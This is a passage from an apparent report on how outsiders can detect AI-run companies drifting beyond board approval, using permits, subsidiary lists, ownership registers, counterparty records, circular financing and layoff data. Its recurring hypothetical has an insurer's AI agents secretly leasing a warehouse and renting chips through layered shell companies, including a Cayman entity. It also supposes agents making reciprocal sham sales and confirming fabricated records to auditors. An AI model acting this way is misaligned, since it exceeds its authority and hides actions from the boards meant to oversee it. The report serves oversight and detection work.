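Even an organization that is accumulating computing capacity may be able to do so without visible construction. If Google replaced the chips in Omaha's Building 1 with the kind that Epoch AI attributes to Building 3, Building 1's computing capacity would nearly triple without another cooling tower. The chip supplier would have a record of the sale, but images and electricity bills might hardly change.

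The second insurer's operation is too small for satellite images to help. Suppose its purchasing agents bought 2,000 H100-equivalents and put them in the warehouse they had leased. The chips would draw 2 to 3 MW, and a satellite image might show a few new boxes on the roof. *How to Catch a GPU* finds that a continuous load of around 1 MW is not distinctive from outside, since large hospitals, hotels and cold-storage warehouses can look the same to a utility.

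Local paperwork would be more helpful. A dry warehouse rarely needs 2 MW, so the landlord would probably have to ask the utility for a bigger connection and the city for an electrical permit. Backup generators might need an air permit too. An investigator with the address could request these records in an afternoon and then ask the insurer what the power was for. But the lease is in a new subsidiary's name, so she would first have to connect that subsidiary to the insurer.

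## Tracing subsidiaries and owners

The investigator has the warehouse's address and wants to know whether the insurer is behind the lease. She can start from the building's permits and the insurer's list of subsidiaries, and hope to find a link between them. She records what she finds in an entity graph, a diagram with a point for each company, person and address and a line for each documented relationship, such as owning, directing or leasing. Every line needs a source and a date so that she can compare the graph with next year's.

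### Where the lines come from

A US listed company's 10-K includes Exhibit 21, which lists the name and place of incorporation of each significant subsidiary. A subsidiary is significant if it accounts for more than 10% of the group's assets or pretax income, or if the group has invested more than 10% of its assets in it. The company may leave out smaller subsidiaries if together they would also stay under 10%. An insurer with $50 billion in assets could therefore hold almost $5 billion in subsidiaries it doesn't list.

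Exhibit 21 also doesn't show which subsidiary owns which, and companies format it as they like. PUDL's open dataset *core sec10k quarterly exhibit 21 company ownership* turns the lists into tables, but it contains some errors made by the machine learning model that extracted the data.

An investigator can also start from the warehouse. The application for its electrical work may name the tenant, and county land records name the landlord and sometimes include a short notice of the lease. The investigator can then look up the tenant in company registers. Delaware, where many American companies incorporate, publishes little about a limited liability company (LLC) beyond its formation date and the agent who accepts legal papers for it. But an LLC that does business in another state usually has to register there too, and some states, such as Texas and Florida, publish managers' names. Some registers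 also allow searches by person. In Estonia, such a search can reveal that two apparently unrelated businesses have the same owner (Teige, 2026, *Estonia Misses EU Deadline on Company Ownership*).

Companies that trade securities or derivatives often need a legal entity identifier, a 20-character code listed in a free public database. They are supposed to report which parent includes them in its accounts, or explain why none does. This helps trace companies that borrow or invest, but a company that only leases a warehouse doesn't need a code.

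Shared addresses and directors can connect companies whose owners are secret, but they are weaker evidence when many other companies share them too. Two companies that share a suite in an ordinary office building are probably connected, while two that share 1209 North Orange Street in Wilmington, Delaware, probably aren't. More than 250,000 companies have used that building as their legal address because a firm there accepts legal papers for them.

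### One group, a year apart

Suppose the second insurer's group changed as follows over a year (all the details are invented):

| Entity | Registered in | Owner | Employees | Year 1 | Year 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Parent | Delaware | Shareholders | 300 | Files the 10-K | Files the 10-K |
| Claims | Ohio | Parent | 4,000 | On the list | On the list |
| Reinsurance | Bermuda | Parent | 12 | On the list | On the list |
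| Property | Delaware | Parent | None | On the list | On the list |
| Software | Delaware | Claims | 150 | On the list | Off the list, still registered |
| Agency | Ohio | Claims | 90 | On the list | Merged into Claims |
| Storage | Delaware | Property | None | Did not exist | Not on the list |
| Overseas | Cayman Islands | Storage | None | Did not exist | Not on the list |
| Warehouse | Delaware | Overseas | None | Did not exist | Not on the list; holds the lease |

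The investigator can track five measures from year to year:

| Measure | Year 1 | Year 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Number of entities | 6 | 8 |
| Depth (levels in the longest ownership chain, including the parent) | 3 | 5 |
| Share in secrecy jurisdictions | 17% | 25% |
| Entities with no employees | 1 | 4 |
| Entities that left the list but are still registered | 0 | 1 |

Secrecy jurisdictions are places that make it hard to find out who owns a company. Published lists of them differ, so the investigator should choose one and keep to it. The table counts only Bermuda and the Cayman Islands as secrecy jurisdictions. If Delaware were included, the shares would be 67% and 88%.

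Someone who read only the 10-Ks would think the group had shrunk, because the number of subsidiaries listed in Exhibit 21 fell from five to three. Leaving out the new companies may be legal, since they are far too small to count as significant.

A group of eight entities is not unusual. *Determinants of Corporate Organizational Structure* (Agarwal, Chen and Utke, 2025) used confidential US tax returns to study 22,218 companies that had subsidiaries. The average company had about eight domestic subsidiaries, in 2.22 levels including the parent. Some companies in every size group had more than 125. Companies create subsidiaries to contain debts and lawsuits, lower their taxes, share a project with a partner, or keep a division separate in case they want to sell it.

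Agency's disappearance therefore needs no explanation once Ohio's register shows the merger. Software's disappearance is worth a phone call, though the insurer may just have cut its list to the legal minimum. Warehouse could exist to limit liability, because if a fire there damages the building next door, the neighbor can usually sue only the LLC. It's much harder to see why an American insurer would put a Cayman company in the middle of a domestic lease with no foreign investors. The investigator should ask what Overseas is for and which executive approved it.

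She may not be able to prove the whole chain. A state filing might name Overseas as Warehouse's manager, but the Cayman register doesn't publish owners. Her only evidence linking Warehouse to the insurer might be that Warehouse gets its mail at Property's office. She should mark that link as probable and look for a second source, such as the signature on the lease.

### Subsidiaries missing from the list

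Outsiders usually can't check whether Exhibit 21 is complete. For *Strategic Subsidiary Disclosure*, Dyreng, Hoopes and colleagues (2020) used confidential returns held by the Internal Revenue Service (IRS), the US tax authority, on which American companies report their foreign corporations. Companies have good reason to file these returns, because leaving one out can cost $10,000 per subsidiary per year and keeps the company's whole tax return open to audit. For each company, country and year, the researchers checked whether the company had a subsidiary there with more than 10% of the group's assets, and whether Exhibit 21 mentioned that country.

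In a 2018 draft that covered 2005 to 2013, Dyreng and colleagues found that companies had omitted a significant subsidiary in about 0.6% of more than 125,000 such combinations. The rate was 1.56% in tax havens and 0.31% elsewhere, and it exceeded 4% in several places, including Bermuda and the Cayman Islands. Companies with more press coverage omitted more subsidiaries, but only in tax havens. The researchers conclude that some companies wanted to avoid embarrassment over their taxes and had little to fear from the SEC, which, as far as the researchers knew, had never fined anyone for an incomplete list. Companies audited by one of the four largest accounting firms omitted fewer subsidiaries. Companies that omitted significant subsidiaries were more likely to correct their accounts later.

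The published version extends the data to 2015 and concludes that most companies comply. It calls its estimates a lower bound because the tax form covers only corporations, and many special-purpose companies are LLCs or partnerships.

Legal omissions are probably a bigger problem for detecting drift than illegal ones. The study looked for subsidiaries with more than a tenth of a group's assets, and AI agents could do a great deal with less than that. A subsidiary's disappearance from the list is also a weak sign. Dyreng and colleagues cite earlier research on Google and Oracle, whose lists changed dramatically with no evidence that the companies had disposed of the subsidiaries.

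### Enron

A special-purpose entity is a company or partnership with one narrow job, often to hold particular assets or debts. Agarwal and colleagues cite a finding that about a quarter of companies that confirmed in their 10-Ks that they used such entities listed none in Exhibit 21. The most famous user was Enron, a Texas energy company that went bankrupt in December 2001.

Under the accounting rules of the time, Enron could keep an entity's debts out of its own accounts if an independent investor controlled the entity and supplied at least 3% of its capital. Enron's chief financial officer, Andrew Fastow, ran two partnerships, LJM1 and LJM2, that acted as the outside investor in many of these entities. In the most damaging deals, Enron gave the entities its own shares, and in return they promised to cover losses on Enron's investments. When the investments and Enron's share price fell together,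 the entities couldn't pay. In October 2001 Enron reduced its shareholders' equity by $1.2 billion, and the next month it restated several years of profits.

Exhibit 21 wouldn't have helped much, because it named hundreds of Cayman companies, most of them unremarkable, and Fastow's partnerships weren't subsidiaries. But a footnote in the 10-K for 2000 disclosed that Enron had done business with partnerships run by a senior officer. It also disclosed that Enron had put about $1.2 billion in assets, including its own shares and rights to more, into new entities that hedged its investments. The proxy statement, which companies send to shareholders before the annual meeting, named the officer as Fastow.

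A graph drawn from these two documents would have contained a loop, because Enron depended on the entities to cover its losses and the entities depended on Enron's shares. It would also have shown that Enron's finance chief, Andrew Fastow, was on the other side of the deals. The sums were much harder to work out. James Chanos, an investor who made money by betting against Enron, told Congress that his firm had read the footnotes repeatedly without being able to tell how the deals affected the company's finances. Enron's filings also left out some links, such as the fact that one of Fastow's subordinates ran another entity, Chewco.

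Enron's directors had approved Fastow's role in the LJM partnerships, but they didn't know how much he was earning from it. Like the second insurer's directors, they had approved something they only partly understood.

### Land and money for data centers

Complicated ownership graphs are normal in AI infrastructure. Meta (2025) announced that funds managed by Blue Owl Capital, an investment firm, would own 80% of the joint venture behind Hyperion, Meta's data center campus in Richland Parish, Louisiana, and that Meta would keep 20%. The buildings and their power, cooling and network equipment will cost about $27 billion. Meta will rent the campus for an initial four years, with options to extend. If it leaves within the first 16 years of operation, it may have to pay the venture a capped amount that depends on the campus's value at the time.

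Bloomberg's *Meta’s Backstop Is Linchpin for $26 Billion AI Data-Center Deal* (2025) reports that the deal keeps the debt off Meta's books. The research group Empower identifies the joint venture as Project Beignet Holdings LLC and the bond issuer as Beignet Investor LLC, which Blue Owl's funds back. Empower's *Louisiana Data Centers* (2026) criticizes the deal because private bonds come with much less public reporting.

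Meta owns only 20% of the venture, so it probably doesn't have to treat the venture as a subsidiary or name it in Exhibit 21. A graph of ownership alone would make Meta look like a minor investor in a building it will occupy entirely, so the investigator should also include leases and guarantees. Enron also used outside investors and kept debt off its books, but Meta announced its partner, the ownership shares and the guarantee, so a reader could quickly draw most of the graph from the press release.

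Land purchases are often more secretive. According to Empower, STACK Infrastructure, a company in Blue Owl's portfolio, bought sites for Amazon's data centers in Bossier and Caddo parishes through subsidiaries with no connection to Amazon, so residents didn't know what was planned. Empower used the tax assessor's records to find approximate locations for some of Louisiana's planned data centers. The state's utility regulator refused to give Empower the agreements between Meta and the local electric utility, calling them confidential. Elsewhere in Louisiana, nondisclosure agreements hid a tech company's talks with local and state officials from residents. *Tech companies and local officials are covering data center talks in NDAs* (Hawkins, 2026) reports that this tactic is used around the country.

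A cloud company has an ordinary motive for buying land through an LLC, because a landowner who learns that the buyer is Amazon will ask for more money. An unfamiliar LLC buying farmland near a power line is therefore almost no evidence that a cloud company has drifted.

### Who can learn the owner's name

A chain of companies usually ends with a beneficial owner, the person who ultimately owns or controls them. In the United States, outsiders have no national register of these owners to consult. A 2021 law required about 32 million companies to report their beneficial owners to FinCEN, the Treasury's financial crime unit, but the database was never open to the public. On August 14, 2026, a final rule permanently exempted all domestic companies. About 20,000 foreign companies must still report, but only their owners who are not US persons, according to Bisanz, Resnikoff and colleagues (2026),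 in *FinCEN Permanently Eliminates BOI Reporting Requirements for US Companies and US Persons*. FinCEN will also delete the information US persons already reported. Banks must still ask for owners' names when a company opens an account, so Warehouse's bank may know more about its owners than any public office does.

The European Union made its beneficial ownership registers public in 2018, generally counting anyone with at least 25% of a company as a beneficial owner. In 2022 the Court of Justice of the European Union struck down unrestricted access as a violation of privacy. At least eight countries then closed their registers to the public, according to Transparency International EU's *Public Access to Beneficial Ownership Registers in the European Union* (2026). Fourteen formally kept them open, but often with fees or identity checks. In September 2026 the court's *Judgment of the Court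 in Case C-798/24* also barred countries from putting shareholders' personal data online with no conditions on access.

Under the current EU directive, people can see a register if they show a legitimate interest. The directive presumes that journalists, civil society groups and academics who work on money laundering have such an interest, as do people who may do business with the company. Countries had until July 10, 2026, to put the detailed rules into law. In September the European Commission sent formal letters to 18 countries that had not declared full compliance. Two months later, Abbott Pugh (2026) found in *Two months on* that only Austria had brought new access rules into force.

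These rules suit people investigating money laundering better than people who suspect drift. An unauthorized lease isn't money laundering, so a journalist asking about Warehouse might not qualify, though its landlord probably would. Asking could also alert the company. Teige reports that Estonia's planned rules could let owners learn that a journalist had looked them up, but not which journalist.

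A register might not help much even with full access. If no shareholder owns 25% of the insurer, an EU register will normally list senior managers as the beneficial owners of its subsidiaries. Their names are already in the annual report, and they may not have chosen the warehouse. Registers are more useful when an organization has come to serve an outsider. In 2018, Transparency International's Czech branch found in Slovakia's public register that the Czech prime minister was the sole beneficiary of a large agricultural company.

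### When companies cost almost nothing

Registering an LLC has long been cheap, but somebody has to keep its books, file its tax returns and remember what it is for. AI agents can do most of that work, so a group could soon run 500 companies as easily as five.

This would make the number of entities much less informative. Agents might sensibly form a separate LLC for every lease and large contract to limit the damage from a lawsuit. If many well-run insurers did this, the second insurer's three new companies would no longer stand out. The depth of the ownership chain would also be somewhat less informative, though a Cayman company in a domestic lease would still need explaining.

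Annual comparisons would also miss more companies. Agents could form a company in February, sign a contract through it in March and dissolve it by October, and a December list would not include it. State registers usually keep the dates of formation and dissolution, so an investigator could still find the company, but she would have to check every month. Smugglers who evade export controls already discard front companies and form new ones, and cheap software would make that easier.

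Software also reduces the work of searching. An investigator's own agents could compare every new LLC in a state with the insurer's known addresses and officers each night. This might not catch a careful insurer, since giving each company its own mailing address costs little. The companies would find it harder to operate without a bank account, a landlord or a supplier.

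## Mapping customers, suppliers and other counterparties

An organization can leave a great deal out of its own reports, but the counterparty to each contract (the customer, supplier, lender or landlord) keeps its own copy, and some counterparties have to publish part of what they know. If the second insurer won't name the firm that now does its legal work, an investigator can look for a firm that names the insurer as a client. She adds what she finds to her graph of subsidiaries and owners, with an arrow for each payment.

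### Records from the other side

| Record | What it can show | What it leaves out |
|---|---|---|
| Material contract, filed as an exhibit | The parties, dates, duties and grounds for ending the contract | Most everyday contracts; often the prices and volumes |
| Related-party disclosures | Deals with directors, executives, large shareholders and their close relatives | Allies with no formal tie to the company |
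| Purchase commitments, in the notes to the accounts | How much the company has promised to spend, often by year | Usually the suppliers' names |
| A supplier's backlog | The value of signed contracts it has yet to fulfill | Usually the customers' names |
| Lenders' filings | Borrowers' names, and sometimes the size of each loan and what the lender thinks it is worth | Most loans from banks and private funds |
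| Procurement databases | The government's suppliers, with amounts and dates | Classified and very small purchases, many subcontractors |
| Court dockets | Contracts and emails that a lawsuit brings into the open | Arbitration, sealed papers, and partners who never fall out |

US listed companies must attach their material contracts to their SEC filings. They can leave out a contract made in the ordinary course of business unless they depend heavily on it. Since 2019 they have been able to black out terms without asking the SEC first, if the terms are immaterial and the company keeps them confidential. When both parties to a contract are listed, both copies are worth finding, because their lawyers may have blacked out different lines.

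A contract that is immaterial to the insurer may be its supplier's most important. The investigator should therefore look for the smallest counterparty that publishes accounts. Even there she may find only that an unnamed customer accounts for more than 10% of revenue.

Lenders' filings are probably the most promising records for the warehouse. A lender that takes equipment as collateral normally files a short public notice with a state, naming the borrower and describing the equipment. If the subsidiary that holds the lease bought servers on credit, a notice may name it and mention servers, but it won't give the size of the loan.

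### How much of the network outsiders recover

*Mapping the AI Supply Chain* (Cen, Gailmard and colleagues, 2026) presents a public map of the AI industry, built from more than 13,000 news articles, press releases and similar documents. A language model extracted the relationships. After cleaning, the map had 4,520 organizations and 37,472 links, counting each relationship once for every month it appeared. The researchers checked 50 random relationships against the sources and confirmed every detail of 45. Four could no longer be checked, and in the last, the model had labeled an established relationship as a proposal.

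The recorded links are mostly real, but this check can't measure how many are missing. About 80% of the links appeared in only one document, and when a search finds most items only once, it has usually missed many others. The search also started from 36 AI developers, so it best covers organizations connected to them and would find few of an insurer's suppliers.

Tax records give some idea of how much commercial databases miss. Hungarian companies report their trade with each other for value-added tax, and *Quantifying firm-level economic systemic risk from nation-wide supply networks* (2021) used these reports to map 91,595 firms in a country of fewer than 10 million people. *Revealing production networks from firm growth dynamics* (2023) used FactSet, a global commercial database, and had 16,401 firms and 178,911 links after dropping firms with too little financial data. *Reconstructing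 supply networks* (2023), a review, concludes that commercial datasets cover a fraction of firms and a very small fraction of links, and don't consistently include the value of transactions. FactSet's coverage is also skewed toward US-listed companies, large firms and large deals, according to *Reconstructing firm-level input-output networks from partial information* (2023).

Researchers fill the gaps with statistics. The growth study, for example, uses the fact that firms that trade with each other tend to grow and shrink together, even after allowing for swings in the whole economy. Methods like this are good at guessing ordinary links, but they would rate a link between an insurer and a reseller of AI chips as improbable, so they won't find it. They could still help to judge how unusual such a link is once somebody has found it another way.

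Even tax data can miss signs of drift. The version of the Hungarian network in *Industry Aware Firm Level Network Reconstruction* (2026) leaves out small transactions and merges companies that belong to the same group. These choices make sense for studying an economy, but they would remove most of the second insurer's odd purchases.

### Patterns to look for

Heavy dependence on one counterparty is common and often harmless, but it deserves more attention when the supplier is the dependent one. For example, a law firm that took on its only client in the month it opened may exist only to receive that client's money.

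That firm would also have no track record. The investigator can compare when a supplier was formed with when it signed its first contract, then look for other customers, employees and an office. New suppliers are not suspicious in themselves, since many links in the Hungarian data disappeared from one period to the next and about as many new ones appeared. Large contracts with three-week-old companies are much rarer, though both export smugglers and honest startups produce them.

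Counterparties may also be under common control, in which case negotiation between them means little. Shared owners, officers or addresses may reveal common control, but shared software won't. Related-party rules are mainly about ownership, corporate positions and family ties, so two companies that use the same AI model for purchasing and sales wouldn't normally count as related.

AI-run companies could cause trouble without anyone planning it. Suppose a board tells its sales agents to raise revenue by 20%, and the agents find that another AI-run company will buy almost anything from them if they buy something of equal value in return. Both boards see growth, and neither would have approved the deals if it had understood them. Checking whether the money a company pays out comes back to it as sales would catch this.

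### Four firms with no outside money

Imagine four separately owned firms: a chipmaker, an investment fund, an AI developer and a cloud company. The chipmaker starts with $100 million in cash, which then goes round once:

| Payment of $100 million | The payer records | The recipient records |
|---|---|---|
| Chipmaker to fund | An investment | New capital |
| Fund to developer | An investment | New capital |
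| Developer to cloud company | The cost of computing | Revenue |
| Cloud company to chipmaker | New equipment | Revenue |

The chipmaker has its $100 million back, and the four firms have reported revenue of $200 million. If the money goes round once in the first year and three times in the second, their combined revenue triples from $200 million to $600 million. The test is to treat the four as one:

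outside money = all cash the four firms received − cash they received from each other

In the second year they received $1.2 billion (3 × 4 × $100 million), all of it from each other, so they received no outside money.

The four separate firms can each truthfully report their own transactions, because the chips exist and the developer used the computing. If one company owned all four, accounting rules would make it cancel the internal sales and report no revenue.

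The chipmaker's cash flow statement looks healthy too. Cash from its sales counts as operating cash flow, while the money it put into the fund appears further down, under investments. An investigator should compare what a company receives from its customers with what it has invested in them, directly or through funds. That is difficult here because a private fund publishes little, and an investigator who can't see the fund's role will see an ordinary chain of sales.

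The example leaves out wages, electricity and the cost of making chips. In reality these would take money out of the loop, which would soon stop unless customers or lenders outside it paid in. When a loop has lasted for years, the question is how much of its money comes from outside.

### Circular financing in the AI industry

In September 2025 Nvidia agreed to invest as much as $100 billion in OpenAI, and OpenAI committed to filling the resulting data centers with millions of Nvidia chips, according to a Bloomberg report quoted by Smith (2025) in *Should we worry about AI's circular deals?* Cloud companies have similar arrangements. Microsoft had invested more than $13 billion in OpenAI by April 2026, and OpenAI has committed to buying another $250 billion of Microsoft's cloud services. Amazon had committed $8 billion to Anthropic by November 2024 and became its main cloud provider. *The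 End of the Foundation Model Era* (2026) points out that Amazon valued this stake partly with internal models because the shares had no market price. A company with such a stake can report a gain on its investment in a customer as well as revenue from that customer.

Some loops are longer. Combining entries in the map by Cen and colleagues reveals one that starts with Microsoft's $1.5 billion investment in G42, a technology company in Abu Dhabi. G42 helped found the investment firm MGX, MGX invested in OpenAI, and OpenAI buys computing from Microsoft. These links don't prove that any of the money Microsoft invested came back to it.

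The sums are hard to establish, even for deals that dozens of journalists cover. By February 2026 Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, was calling the $100 billion "never a commitment", according to The News International's *Is Nvidia's OpenAI financing deal circular risk?* (2026). Other reports that month put the likely investment at about $20 billion. In July, *英伟达7500亿美元AI交易引争议，“循环融资”风险再受关注* (2026), by the Chinese financial news agency 财联社, described talks about a guarantee of up to $250 billion for OpenAI's data center leases and $350 billion in financing for its chips. In August Nvidia signed a guarantee of $105 billion, according to Francis's *Is there an AI bubble?*, an online map of these deals that he maintains alone. He draws letters of intent as dashed lines, and investigators should do the same.

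Critics have two main worries. The first is that sellers who finance their own customers make demand look stronger than it is. Francis compares this with Lucent and Nortel, which lent customers the money to buy their telecom equipment, booked the sales, and later wrote off the loans. Foroohar (2026), in *This is the problem with the circular AI economy*, likens Nvidia's financing to a Jenga tower. The second is that losses would happen at the same time. If OpenAI ran short of money, Nvidia would lose sales just as its shares in OpenAI fell and its guarantee came due. The International Monetary Fund calls this "wrong-way risk".

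Huang replies that the deals aren't circular because Nvidia puts in a little money and gets back a lot. He has also called the charge ridiculous in CoreWeave's case, since Nvidia invested only a small part of what the cloud company would need to raise. Outside money does enter this network, because hyperscalers with large businesses of their own provide more than half of Nvidia's data center revenue, and AI developers have paying customers too. But some of the hyperscalers' purchases serve those same AI developers, and Huang's claim that Nvidia puts in only a little is harder to defend. By Francis's count, Nvidia's stakes in its customers grew from about $7 billion to $99 billion in the year to July 2026, slightly more than its revenue for the quarter ending that month.

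None of this shows that Nvidia or OpenAI has drifted. Their leaders announced many of the deals, and investors who disliked the deals could sell. Loops are so common among AI companies that finding one is almost no evidence of drift, though it would be evidence at an insurer. These deals were also easy for outsiders to map, since companies like to publicize large partnerships. Francis chose his deals because they were circular, so his map can't show what share of the industry's money moves in loops.

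Guarantees and future leases are harder to see than investments. In November 2026 the Federal Reserve added up such obligations at seven companies, including Nvidia, Microsoft and Oracle. Lichtenberg (2026) reports in *The Fed's first close look at the AI buildout finds $3 trillion* that the companies had signed more than $1 trillion in leases that hadn't started, and more than $2 trillion in guarantees and contracts that require payment whether or not the buyer uses the service. None of this counts as debt on their balance sheets. Michael Barr, a Fed governor, warned that it is hard to know who bears the risk.

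### Anthropic's commitments

A single filing can reveal more than months of mapping. The best outside estimate of Anthropic's computing at the end of 2025 relied on a competitor's leaked memo. When Anthropic later prepared to sell shares to the public, it had to file a detailed description of its business with the SEC. In early November 2026, an amendment to that filing disclosed $895.4 billion in purchase and lease commitments, mostly for computing, and quarterly revenue of $16.96 billion (EconoTimes, *Anthropic Discloses $895.4 Billion in Commitments, $16.96 Billion Q3 Revenue*, 2026). The commitments equal about 13 years of revenue at that quarter's rate.

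A further amendment on November 10 raised Anthropic's total compute commitments to $900.9 billion. Of this, $70.7 billion is due in the 12 months after September 30, and $451.6 billion before the end of 2030, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic’s $900.9 Billion Compute Commitments Stretch to 2045* (2026). The first year's payments slightly exceed Anthropic's annual revenue at its third-quarter rate, so it will have to keep growing or raise more money.

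Radar Digital notes in *Anthropic reveals US$ 895.4 billion in AI commitments* (2026) that $213.8 billion of the headline figure depended on conditions or came with a right to terminate. Another $150 billion to $175 billion in estimated computing payments lay outside the total. The same filing therefore supports a total anywhere from about $680 billion to $1.07 trillion, depending on what is included.

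The schedule also gives outsiders a dated plan to compare with suppliers' accounts in later years, though a company that stays private never has to publish one.

### What counterparties notice, and whether they speak up

Counterparties could notice changes long before they appear in a filing. A supplier's account manager finds that the purchasing manager she used to call has left and nobody replaced him. Contract changes arrive at night, and replies take seconds. These are signs of automation, and the first insurer's suppliers would notice them too. Drift is more likely if the customer asks her to bill a company she has never heard of, accepts a worse price in return for secrecy, or orders something it has no obvious use for.

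She has little reason to tell anyone. The customer pays, the contract probably forbids her to discuss it, and she doesn't know what the board approved. If she asks, an AI agent may tell her that everything is in order.

Some counterparties have their own reasons to check. A landlord who signs a six-year lease wants to be able to enforce it, so he may demand proof that the signer had authority. If that proof is a board resolution the directors don't remember passing, it would be strong evidence of drift, but it would stay in the landlord's files until somebody asked for it. Auditors routinely write to a company's customers to confirm how much those customers owe, but if both companies are AI-run, one agent may confirm what another invented.

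Lenders probably have the best combination of motive and power. They lose money if a borrower quietly turns into a different kind of business, and their contracts often let them demand accounts, limit new debts or call in the loan. They would normally raise a problem with the borrower in private, so outsiders might see only the result, such as a higher interest rate, an amended loan agreement or a fund marking down the value of its loan.

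## Reading job postings, layoff notices and revenue per employee

Employees are counterparties too, and unlike a landlord or a lender, they see the work from inside. A listed company's headcount, job ads and layoff notices are public, and an investigator can build three measures from records like these. All three mainly track how much the organization has automated, and they do even that less reliably than one might expect.

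### Three measures and an example

revenue per employee = annual revenue ÷ average number of employees

Revenue and headcount both come from the 10-K. The headcount is for a single date, so it is better to average this year's figure with last year's. For an insurer, the investigator should leave investment income out of revenue because it moves with the markets.

share of postings in a function = new postings in that function ÷ all new postings

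A function is a kind of work, such as claims or internal audit. The investigator can copy the ads from the company's careers page every week or buy them from a data vendor, then remove duplicates and sort them by job title. She should count only new ads, because ads for hard-to-fill jobs stay up for months. One ad can also cover ten hires, and companies advertise some jobs they don't intend to fill.

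compute share = compute spending ÷ (compute spending + payroll)

The ratio of computing spending to payroll comes closest to measuring how far machines have replaced people, but it is also the hardest to calculate. Companies seldom itemize their computing, and few US companies publish their total payroll, so an outsider has to multiply the headcount by a guess at average pay. Payroll should get easier to find, because listed US companies are due to break out employee pay in the notes to their accounts under an accounting rule for fiscal years that begin after December 15, 2026.

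Here are the three measures for the first insurer, whose board voted for automation and laid off 3,000 people (the figures are invented):

| | Year 1 | Year 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Revenue | $6.0 billion | $6.3 billion |
| Average number of employees | 7,500 | 4,500 |
| **Revenue per employee** | $800,000 | $1,400,000 |
| Payroll, with benefits | $750 million | $495 million |
| Compute spending | $25 million | $165 million |
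| **Compute share** | 3% | 25% |
| New job postings | 1,000 | 200 |
| **Claims and underwriting** | 600 (60%) | 40 (20%) |
| **Software and data** | 150 (15%) | 90 (45%) |
| **Audit, legal, compliance and board support** | 20 (2%) | 4 (2%) |
| **Everything else** | 230 (23%) | 66 (33%) |

All three measures point to heavy automation, and in this case they are right. But revenue per employee would have risen just as much in several other ways:

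| What happened in year 2 | Revenue | Employees | Revenue per employee | Compute share |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI took over 3,000 jobs | $6.3 billion | 4,500 | $1,400,000 | 25% |
| An outside claims firm took over 3,000 jobs | $6.3 billion | 4,500 | $1,400,000 | 5% |
| The insurer dismissed 3,000 people and brought them back as contractors | $6.3 billion | 4,500 | $1,400,000 | 5% |
| Premiums rose 75% and nobody left | $10.5 billion | 7,500 | $1,400,000 | 3% |

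A 75% price rise would be extraordinary for most insurers, though freight insurers can charge far more when a war makes a shipping route dangerous. Outsourcing is a more common source of error. Ads for claims staff would disappear just as they do under automation, so the mix of postings wouldn't distinguish the two. The investigator could check whether a claims firm or staffing agency has started advertising similar jobs in the same towns.

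The compute share seems to separate automation from the rest only if the insurer pays for the computing itself. If the insurer buys automated claims handling from a software company for a fee per claim, the software company pays for the computing. The insurer's compute share could then stay at 5% after AI had taken over nearly all the work.

An outsider can't use any of this to tell the first insurer from the second. Suppose the second insurer has the same figures, except that its agents also rent the 2,000 H100-equivalents for $35 million a year without the board's approval. Its true compute share is then 29% instead of 25%. An ordinary error in estimating salaries could make the first insurer look the same. An outsider who guessed its average pay at $90,000 when it was really $110,000 would also get 29%.

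### Two records of the same layoffs

Layoff notices might make these estimates unnecessary, because a state can ask employers directly whether they have replaced people with machines. Since March 2025, New York has required employers filing a notice under the state's Worker Adjustment and Retraining Notification (WARN) Act to indicate with a checkbox whether "technological innovation or automation" contributed to the layoffs. If an employer marks the box, the state asks which technology was responsible.

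After a little more than a year, more than 160 companies had filed notices and none had marked the box, according to National Law Review's *New York WARN Act* (2026). They included Amazon, Goldman Sachs and Morgan Stanley, which have all talked publicly about adopting AI (HR Grapevine, *WARN filings*). Later filings don't seem to have changed the picture. In December, Giella's *These states require companies to admit AI is taking your job* (2026) still reported no notices citing AI. One of the largest recent notices, which the state posted on November 30, covers 731 workers at the law firm Weil, Gotshal & Manges. Money Tracker Daily's *Weil, Gotshal & Manges Layoffs in New York* (2026) lists the reason only as "Other". Nothing in the notice connects the office closure to AI or rules AI out.

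By contrast, Challenger, Gray & Christmas, a firm that helps dismissed workers find jobs and counts announced job cuts, attributes 142,393 of the US cuts announced in 2026 through November to AI, up from 54,694 in the same period of 2025. AI accounted for 21% of the 2026 total. The firm's chief revenue officer noted that the companies blaming AI in November included insurers and makers of consumer products as well as technology companies.

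SkillSyncer, which tracks layoffs, had recorded 267 rounds of layoffs by July 1, 2026, and employers cited AI or automation as a contributing cause in 56% of them. In a Gallup survey of workers, only 1% of those who had been laid off gave AI as the main reason. These figures come from National Law Review's *New York Bill Could Create the Nation's First System* (2026).

| Record | Who names the cause | What they are asked or say | Share blaming AI |
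|---|---|---|---|
| New York layoff notices | The employer, to the state | Whether automation contributed | 0% of companies |
| Gallup poll | Laid-off workers | The main reason | 1% of workers |
| Challenger's count | Mostly the employer, in public | The reason for the cut | 21% of jobs |
| SkillSyncer's count | The employer, in public | Any contributing cause | 56% of layoff rounds |

These records cover different places and periods, and some count jobs while others count companies. Still, New York's zero is hard to attribute to chance. Nationally, AI accounted for almost 5% of layoffs in 2025, according to a senator's memo reproduced in Smith Moses' *Businesses Must Report AI Hiring*, a page on a bill-tracking site. If 5% of companies had a layoff to blame on AI and admitted it, the probability that none of 160 would do so is 0.95¹⁶⁰, or about 1 in 3,700. At Gallup's rate of 1%, it is about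 1 in 5, so the New York record would be unsurprising if AI were very rarely a cause. But the state asks only whether automation contributed to a layoff, which is much more likely to be true than that it was the main reason, so one would expect more than 1% of companies to mark the box.

### Why companies answer differently

Employers leave the box blank partly for legal reasons. A dismissed worker's lawyer can use the notice, an official document, against the company in court, and naming the software would tell that lawyer what to ask for. Leaving the box blank carries little risk. The employment lawyer Michael Goldfarb told Giella that without clear guidance, "a checkbox is only going to be a checkbox." New York added the question without amending the WARN Act, so employers can argue that the answer is optional.

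The cause is also often unclear. It is clear when a chatbot replaces a call center, but more often AI makes a team faster, the company decides a year later that the team is too large, and a manager calls the cuts a restructuring. *Legislature passes AI reporting requirement* (Post-Journal, 2026) quotes a smaller example from George Borrello, a New York state senator, who isn't sure whether writing an ad with ChatGPT instead of hiring a marketer counts. An employer could answer either way in good faith.

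Companies have an incentive to attribute layoffs to AI in public, because shareholders would rather hear that a company is cutting jobs because it has become more efficient than that sales are weak or that it hired too many people. In a letter to shareholders, Jack Dorsey, the chief executive of the payments company Block, gave AI as the reason for cutting its workforce from about 10,000 employees to fewer than 6,000. Some of the jobs in Challenger's count would probably have been cut without AI.

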